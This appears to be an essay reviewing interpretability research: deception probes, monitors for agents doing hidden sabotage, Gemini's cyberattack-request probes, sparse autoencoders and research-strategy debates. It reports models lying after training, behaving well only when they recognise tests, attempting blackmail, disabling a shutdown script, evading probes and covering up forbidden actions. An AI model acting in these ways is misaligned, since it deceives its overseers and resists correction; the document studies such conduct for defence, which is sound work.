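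On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so an ally-trained probe's AUROC for detecting the truth and its AUROC for detecting the prescribed answer must add up to 1. A probe with an AUROC near 0 for the truth therefore detects the prescribed answer almost perfectly.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. A researcher who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth. Reversing the first probe's predictions would correct them on rival trials but make them wrong on ally trials.

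The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled deceptive ones, so the comparison was not quite fair. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the input. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of trial again reached 1.000, but only in deeper layers, and no model deceived rivals reliably. Jayabahu does not claim that the same ambiguity caused the failures in other studies.

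Jayabahu also tried to change the model's answers by steering, which means adding a probe's direction to the activations. In the reward-trained model, steering with the second probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a model that was only instructed to deceive, steering with the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93% on rival trials with a secret bit of 1. The other direction moved it only between 37% and 52%. The direction from the probe that predicted the truth better thus had less influence on the model's behaviour, though adding the same vector on every trial is a crude test of what the model uses.

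Training on both kinds of trial requires labelled examples of deception, which may be rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes trained on 1 to 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positives, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on both spam and dishonesty. With 50 or more positive examples, the advantage almost disappeared. Spam is a simple concept for current models, so the result may not extend to subtle forms of misbehaviour.

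### Trained lies and sabotage

In most of these tests, a prompt had led the model to lie, but the safety concern is that a model could learn to deceive during training. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 "model organisms", models with a planted fault. One acted as though its user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers used each model's written reasoning to check that it held the belief it denied.

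On lies produced by prompts, two kinds of probe and a detector based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. On lies produced by training, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues concluded that the strong hope is currently far from being met and that the weak one is still plausible.

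Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results with more data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. Half of the transcripts contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier in the conversation. Their largest probe is a small transformer that combines activations from several layers and many word positions.

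They tested the probes on agents, which are models that act through software tools. In 14 scenarios, an agent received an ordinary task and, in some runs, an instruction to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for a "Yes" and a "No" answer. The probes' best AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language-model monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

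The gap was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. The researchers set each threshold using the test data, so a deployed monitor might do worse. They also counted an agent's steps before it began the side task as harmless, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the hidden instruction. But the agents were following an instruction, and an agent that decided on sabotage by itself might have different activations.

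The new probes also worked fairly well on trained lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on seven of Cooney's model organisms and one of their own. The AUROC was above 0.9 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. The median for the largest probe, 0.908, was no better than the 0.913 from a much simpler method, which is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". The apparent reversal of Cooney's result may also come partly from the different measures, since balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold.

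In one study, researchers built a model organism that steered paying customers towards a fictional company and denied doing so. A probe detected the false denials with an AUROC of 0.997 when the model was talking to a paying customer, but 0.75 for the same denials when it was talking to a free user, whom it did not steer. A probe may therefore miss a hidden goal if researchers question the model in a situation where the goal is inactive.

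Detecting falsehoods also does not catch every kind of deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately left such cases out. They also cite work on probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, including a 2026 paper by Bergen and colleagues at the company Goodfire. Several studies have found that models can come to evade probes, so developers need to retest a monitor as the model changes.

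### Monitoring requests to Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the research that led to them, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short conversations and tested them on several kinds of input absent from the training data, including prompts close to a million word pieces long. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a monitor.

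| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, attacks in long inputs | Missed, disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over positions | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Windowed probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in long inputs because it averages its score over all positions. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 positions that score 10 each, and every other position scores −1. In an input of 500 positions, the average is 0.1, just above an alarm threshold of zero. In an input of 100,000 positions, it is −0.99. An attention probe, which learns which positions to weight most, had much the same problem. The windowed probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring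 positions and keeps the highest, so the request would score 10 however long the input is.

Keeping the highest score can cause the opposite problem, since a long harmless input has many chances to produce one high value. One probe that used this method raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless inputs. No probe was best on every test, and even the windowed probe missed over 40% of the attacks that another model had disguised by rewriting them as part of a story.

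Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of monitor. They used the probe's score alone for clear cases and sent cases with intermediate scores to Gemini Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone, although the margins of error overlapped, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

### How many alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, r the share of attacks that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags. Then

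share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The windowed probe caught 91.4% of short attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. The following results show what those rates would give for a million prompts, using invented numbers of attacks.

| Attacks per million prompts | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,142 | 6,930 | 57% |
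| 1,000 | 914 | 6,993 | 12% |
| 100 | 91 | 6,999 | 1.3% |

Every row describes the same probe, with the same AUROC. With 100 attacks per million prompts, nearly 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Blocking all of those users would be hard to justify, so Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set their thresholds. Another of their probes flagged only 0.1% of ordinary prompts but missed slightly more attacks. At the same attack rate, it would raise about 90 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so 8% would be real.

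A second check helps much more. In the last row, the windowed probe would send 7,090 prompts to Gemini Flash, less than 1% of the total. If Flash's errors were independent of the probe's, Flash would confirm 84 of the real alarms and only 21 of the false ones, so 80% of the confirmed alarms would be real. The true figure would probably be lower, because the two monitors are likely to misclassify some of the same prompts. Both raised false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity, the probe 7% of the time and Flash 14%.

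False alarms also add up when a monitor checks each step of a long task. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 1% per step, an honest agent that took 100 steps would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Errors within one task probably cluster, which would lower that chance, but a developer would still need a way to handle many false alarms.

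## Sparse autoencoders, a second method that spread fast

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to label. Developers can collect examples of cyberattacks, for instance, but not of a danger that nobody has imagined. From 2023, many interpretability researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would remove this limit. An SAE is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. SAEs became popular quickly, but within about two years one of the leading teams had cut back its work on them. Their history helps show which parts of probing's rise and decline were specific to probing.

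### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more features than an activation has coordinates. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap. The overlap causes little confusion when only a few features are active at once, but it means that a single coordinate contributes to many unrelated features.

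An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, one for each feature, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets most of the numbers to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 32 features for every coordinate, which comes to 73,728 features for a small version of Google's Gemma 2 model. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

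loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. In an invented example, the activation is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and the dictionary has three directions: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8).

| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of the z values | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
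| 3a + 4b | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 5c | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4.95c | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 4.95 | 0.4975 |

Without the penalty, the second and third rows would be equally good. The penalty leads the SAE to use one feature instead of two, and to make that feature's value smaller even though this adds a small error. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly.

The loss doesn't determine which features the SAE will find. If the dictionary contained two copies of c, using each at 2.5 would give the same loss as using one at 5. Christopher Potts, the Stanford researcher whose lecture slides included the misleading addition network, has pointed out that a concept can be split across several features this way without increasing the loss.

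For each feature, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, as a linear probe does. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) therefore treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Researchers still have to name the property each feature represents, but they can do so after training. Usually a language model writes a description of the feature based on passages in which the feature is active. Researchers then score the description by how well a model can use it to predict where else the feature will be active.

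### From small models to the Golden Gate Bridge

Researchers had used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on word embeddings as early as 2017. The current wave began in September 2023 with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham and colleagues, and a paper from Anthropic the following month. Both studied small models and found features that people could easily understand, such as one for legal terms. In a 2024 progress report, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to do basic science on SAEs and to scale them to larger models.

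In May 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside one of its Claude models, and the model then brought up the bridge in all its answers. Potts thinks this demonstration led the field to commit to SAEs. In informal notes from 2026, he writes that people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing from roughly 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. He had publicly called the field's convergence on SAEs premature in August 2024, arguing that they had no record of empirical success that would justify neglecting the alternatives. According to Potts, Anthropic did not compare SAEs with strong baselines in the Golden Gate work, such as asking the model to mention the bridge.

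Potts has a stake in the matter because he works on causal methods that compete with SAEs and co-wrote AxBench, one of the most damaging tests of SAEs. But his remark about the lack of evidence fits what SAE researchers themselves found. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could list only three earlier studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, each a single detailed example.

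### Tests against simple baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared how well different methods detect a concept in a passage and steer a model to write about it. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from published descriptions of SAE features, so every concept was one that an SAE had supposedly found. They gave the methods that need labels 144 examples per concept. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

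| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

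The linear probe easily beat SAEs at detection but did worse at steering, again showing that the best direction for predicting a property may be a poor one for changing the output. The difference between average activations, even simpler to compute than a probe, beat SAEs at both tasks.

The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the feature. Much of the original deficit therefore came from bad descriptions rather than missing features. But a classifier that only counted words scored about as high as the SAE did with this selection method.

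Jørgensen and Hansen based their 2026 reply on this weakness in the descriptions. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score but remained below prompting. They call the paper a "partial rebuttal". They had filtered the features partly by a measure of each feature's effect on the output, but dropping that filter made little difference. Features that tracked a tag usually also steered the model towards it, which is good evidence that the features are more than correlations.

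The comparison with LoRA is less reliable because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, while the SAE scores come from the features that best matched a tag. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests they were easier. And choosing features this way requires labelled data, so SAEs lose their main advantage over probes.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs could make better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained probes on 16 or 128 SAE features instead of on the whole activation. They chose the best method for each task on one set of examples and scored it on another, first with only ordinary methods and then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.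 Adding them also did not help on average when examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did not beat ordinary ones when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on a French translation of the text.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced. Their usual SAE probes, which read only the last word position, beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. When the probes could use every position, this rose to 19.6%, but the baseline still read only the last one. When it could also use every position, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the project, they say they were misled several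 times by promising results that disappeared against a stronger baseline, and admit that "we really wanted SAEs to win".

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team that had made SAEs its priority, reported their own negative results. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on other datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. A linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new data. Probes limited to about 20 SAE features were almost perfect on data like the training set but distinctly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

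Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations. By the data-processing inequality, an SAE can't add information to the activation, so it could only help a probe by presenting the information in a form that makes the probe less likely to learn accidental patterns.

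Marks, an SAE researcher at Anthropic, objected that this test was unfair. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because the test also assumes that classifiers based on a few human concepts are more reliable. He added that a linear probe used only as a classifier should not count as interpretability, since nobody looks at the direction it finds. On that view, the probe's success counts against interpretability in general and does not restore probing as a way of explaining models. The result still counts against SAEs as a practical tool, because safety researchers want to detect harmful requests.

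The team gave several reasons for reducing its work on SAEs. Neel Nanda, a team member, said in the exchange with Marks that the detection results alone would not have changed his mind. He also cited other failed applications, known defects such as missing features, and the narrowness of the successes, saying "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but said they were not giving up on them.

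Potts holds that most negative evaluations had little influence until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs, and that opinion then shifted irrationally fast. The record supports this only in part. Smith and colleagues said three parallel studies had influenced them. AxBench came from outside, but members of the Google DeepMind team had co-written the other two, including the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. There had also been little published criticism to ignore. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers reporting that SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. The reversal came about two months after AxBench, so it is hard to tell whether people were waiting for insiders or for evidence.

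### SAEs on random networks

The practical tests did not show whether SAEs find what a network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined this by training SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about the same on interpretability as features from the trained models. In a control where a trained model received a new random vector for each word every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

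Zhang and Bowman had found something similar when they probed untrained networks. These networks still preserve the words they receive, so an SAE can find features that correspond to those words. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the usual scores did not measure. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, while in the random models most features still responded to only one word or a few.

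Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They began with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the best recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

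They then trained SAEs on real language models while fixing the encoder or the decoder at random values, or keeping the decoder's directions close to random ones.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

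The version with nearly random directions still had room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical. A direction made of 0.8 times a random unit vector plus 0.6 times a learned unit vector at right angles to it meets that condition, and has a similarity of 0.6 with the learned vector. So a match between this version and a fully trained SAE doesn't show that learning was unnecessary, but it does show that the standard scores barely distinguish a fully trained SAE from a heavily constrained one.

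### What SAEs were still good for

Smith and colleagues found SAEs useful for checking their data. One of the features that best separated harmless from harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts included questions. They rewrote the data before training the linear probe, so SAEs contributed to the probe's near-perfect score. Kantamneni and colleagues discovered through an SAE feature that the AI-written texts in one dataset were more likely than the human ones to end with a full stop.

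Kantamneni and colleagues found this flaw with the SAE first, and later found it with an ordinary probe by running the probe over a large body of text and looking at where it scored highest. They point out that an SAE has many separate features to inspect, compared with a probe's single direction. In another case, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical sentences was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe on examples mislabelled in a well-known dataset.

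A co-author of the Google DeepMind report compared SAEs to clustering, a standard way of sorting unlabeled data into groups. He considered them useful for suggesting hypotheses but doubted that they reveal a model's true concepts. He was also unsure whether they suggest better hypotheses than tools that take fewer resources. Marks reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in one exercise where teams tried to find a model's hidden goal.

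Research on SAEs has continued. Google DeepMind released a second large collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, and researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme described SAEs as a valuable tool and proposed a new version in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026). But the larger ambition of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts has faded. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from this long-term aim and towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

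### Neurons and written explanations

Some researchers now question the reason for using SAEs. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons, the hidden units in the non-attention step of a transformer layer, because many are active on unrelated inputs, which they took as a sign of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field, himself included, misread that evidence. In his account, the last layer of a famous image network looked incoherent because of faults in the network's design and weak tools, and 99 to 100% of its neurons become easy to interpret once the design is improved. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

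The idea is already attracting followers. On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia, the main website for browsing SAE features, announced in its publication *The Residual Stream* that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. The history of SAEs and probes is a reason to check which comparisons the new studies include.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, compared neurons with random directions, which tests whether neurons are special or whether any direction would look meaningful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, intervened on neurons by switching them off or moving their outputs to other layers. They examined both what makes a neuron active and what it adds to the activation, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

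*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) made the kind of practical comparison in which SAEs had done poorly. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but classifiers trained on labelled examples again usually did better still. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Since neurons need no extra training, this is a more favourable result than SAEs had on AxBench.

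Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replace the dictionary of features with text. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Anthropic's public explainer, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that earlier tools such as SAEs taught researchers a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", because their outputs still need interpreting.

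Readable text again raises the problem that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that training rewards only the reconstruction and does not directly encourage faithful descriptions. They therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompt. They also tested whether the tool helped AI agents find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the tool did better than the baselines. Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, had seen SAE results disappear against stronger baselines a year earlier.

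### How the two histories compare

SAEs cost far more to train than probes. Potts estimates that reproducing Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope collection would take $210,000 to $350,000 in training compute alone. SAEs still spread fast, which weakens the idea that probing became popular because it was cheap. However, a single SAE can cost much less (Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor), and most users could download one for free. Both methods may have spread because other people had already done the expensive work, with linguists annotating the sentences for early probing studies and large laboratories training the SAEs.

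Both methods became popular because of claims that had little evidence. Early probing papers showed that properties were decodable, which many readers took to mean that models used them. Many also took the readable features in early SAE papers to be the model's real concepts. SAEs did have some causal evidence from the start, since strengthening a feature could change what a model wrote, but that did not show they were better than simpler methods.

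Random baselines came sooner for SAEs than for probes. The first clear warning about probes on untrained networks came three years after the first probing studies, whereas Anthropic's October 2023 paper already compared a trained one-layer model with a random one. The two models had different interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in small models, but it narrowed as the models grew, so the early result did not extend to the larger models that people cared about most.

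Some of the most effective critics of probing and SAEs had used the methods themselves. Hewitt published the structural probe and the control tasks in the same year, and members of the Google DeepMind team helped test the SAEs they had promoted. Outside critics mattered more for SAEs, because AxBench came from a group that favoured other methods.

The reversal was much faster for SAEs than for probing, at least in what leading researchers said. There seems to be no yearly count of SAE papers to compare with their statements. Critics of probing spent years debating what a score meant, while probing's share of papers on interpreting language models showed no clear fall. SAE critics could point to a simpler method that scored higher on the same task. The field may also have turned quickly because a few laboratories trained most of the large SAEs and many others followed their lead, but this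 is a guess.

Both methods are still useful, but for less than their supporters once hoped. Probes are good at detecting properties people can already label, and SAEs can suggest others that nobody had thought to label.

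## How researchers argue about what to work on

Drawing on the experience that led them to cut back their work on SAEs, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, and they asked other researchers to do the same. Four days later Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of full reverse-engineering. Anthropic's team explained its own change of direction in December 2026. All of them are relying on predictions about the future, but we can check some of their arguments against the history of probing.

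### Starting from a problem

The Google DeepMind team advises researchers to start with a safety goal, which it calls a North Star. One such goal is to stop models from acting differently during tests. The goal concerns future models, so nobody can study it directly. Researchers therefore pick a proxy task that they can measure on a current model and that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop new ones only if those fail.

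The team's main example is work by Lindsey's group at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. As Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Lindsey's group compared activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". The difference is a steering vector:

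v = h(test) − h(real user)

The researchers then subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran, where α sets the strength:

h′ = h − αv

With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

The probing literature gives a reason to be cautious about this striking result. A direction that separates two prompts may carry other features, just as the gender direction in Kumar's example also carried profession. If this vector contained something related to good behaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the 8% instead of revealing it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues raise a similar worry, though they don't think it explains this case. They also report that several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but, unlike this one, did not lead it to attempt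 blackmail. Checking what the model says about being tested is therefore not enough to choose the right vector.

Sometimes the simplest method does not use activations. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

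Early probing studies would have benefited from this preference for simple comparisons. Zhang and Bowman's comparison with an untrained network, for example, takes very little work.

The advice about proxy tasks is harder to apply, because probing always had a metric to improve. Accuracy on part-of-speech tags was objective and easy to measure and compare. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would convince you that you had moved closer to the real goal. If the goal is to know how a model uses grammar, 97% accuracy on tags fails this test. But researchers in 2016 would have had to state their goal before they could apply the test, and many early papers left the goal vague. The same team made this mistake with SAEs, spending the first half of 2024 reducing reconstruction error without knowing how low it had to be or what reducing it would allow anyone to do.

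### Two weeks to find something

The team also limits how long its members may follow their curiosity. It aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and recommends stepping back every few days to ask what the main idea is. At the end of the period, researchers should look for an objective task that confirms what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the deadline once, by a fixed amount. The team accepts that some research needs longer.

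We can't tell from the probing literature whether time limits on projects help, because papers rarely report how much time went into dead ends. In the Othello work, testing the "mine" and "yours" labels took only a linear probe, but someone had to think of those labels first, and a deadline might have ended the project before anyone did.

Members of Lindsey's group instead start with a question that interests them and try many things until they understand what is going on, using objective tasks mostly as a final check. In one project, they asked what a model's "assistant" persona is and worked for a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the persona, which led to a testable question about whether strengthening it would make the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think this freedom suits Lindsey's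 group because it has early access to new models and good "research taste", but they doubt that most of their readers are in the same position.

### Why Anthropic's team changed direction

Anthropic's team has since moved closer to present problems too. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey gives several reasons based on the state of current models.

One argument for working on ways to read activations is that developers may be losing their easiest way to monitor models, which is to read their outputs and written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more reasoning happens only in activations, monitors will have to read them.

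Another reason is that there are now real incidents to investigate. Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation prompted it, and they have to explain what they find to the public. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's behaviour. These needs would exist even if reverse-engineering were going well.

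A probe may be enough for monitoring, which only has to predict danger. But an investigator who says that a model acted *because* it expected to avoid detection is claiming that the model used that expectation. Decoding the expectation from the model's activations would not show this, just as decoding parts of speech from BERT's activations did not show that BERT used them. Investigators would also need to run an intervention and rule out the ways it could mislead them.

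The field is small enough that a few teams' choices matter. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability.

### The case for full understanding

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares the choice to two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess the cause from them, or she can use a debugger, which shows everything the program is doing, and may see at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a full understanding of networks would help most when a model's behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, for example when the model may be scheming.

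He also argues that future systems will probably be very different from present ones, and that a researcher who knows why a safety method works has some chance of predicting when it will fail, whereas a method that merely seems to work will fail without warning. The monitoring results fit this argument. Probes for deception that did well on lies produced by prompts did much worse on lies produced by training, and nobody had a theory that predicted how much worse.

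A commenter on Gao's essay adds that pragmatic methods may become less useful as researchers use them. Most of them find a signal of bad behaviour and then use it to change or select models, which favours models that hide the signal. If researchers understood what caused the behaviour, they could correct the underlying fault.

Gao also rejects the claim that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its written explanation and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also replace everything outside a proposed circuit with average values and check whether the behaviour survives. He reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised, which leaves plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, he cites the shrinking size of circuits. Wang's circuit for identifying indirect objects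 has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, while his own team's circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. His team found these circuits in small models it had trained to be sparse, but he guesses that the methods could extend to existing models.

Another commenter doubts that the goal makes sense. A large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The backup heads in Wang's circuit illustrate how hard that is. The commenter asks how ambitious researchers differ from pragmatic ones if they settle for good but incomplete explanations.

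Some researchers argue for interpretability work because they hope it will reveal things that no amount of testing could. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes one such plan at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Researchers would watch a model during training to detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. They would then train the model to lower the estimate. The method is meant to work even if nobody has ever seen the model fail, whereas a supervised probe needs examples of failure. It is still a plan, and several of its parts do not exist.

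Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a broader objection in a comment on the Google DeepMind post. He argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that planning for impact steers people away from them. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone followed plans that would pay off within ten years. One reply was that nearly all progress comes from small steps. The Google DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it.

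Probing gives Ngo's side some support. When Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016, they wanted to understand the layers of image networks. Ten years later Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, a use nobody could have planned for in 2016. The Othello work began with a toy model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now set a higher bar for taking on toy-model work, yet they cite the Othello model's linear board representation as an example of what interpretability can discover. These two cases don't show how many other curiosity-driven projects produced nothing useful, so we can't tell from them what share of a field should work this way.

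### Metrics and outsiders

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that a field still working out its goals should be free to explore, without benchmarks, fixed metrics or settled rules about what counts as a result. The history of probing supports their argument. A metric fixes what people think is worth measuring, which in 2018 was accuracy. A contest for the highest accuracy would have rewarded increasingly powerful probes, which are the most able to learn the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang contributed by questioning whether accuracy was a good measure.

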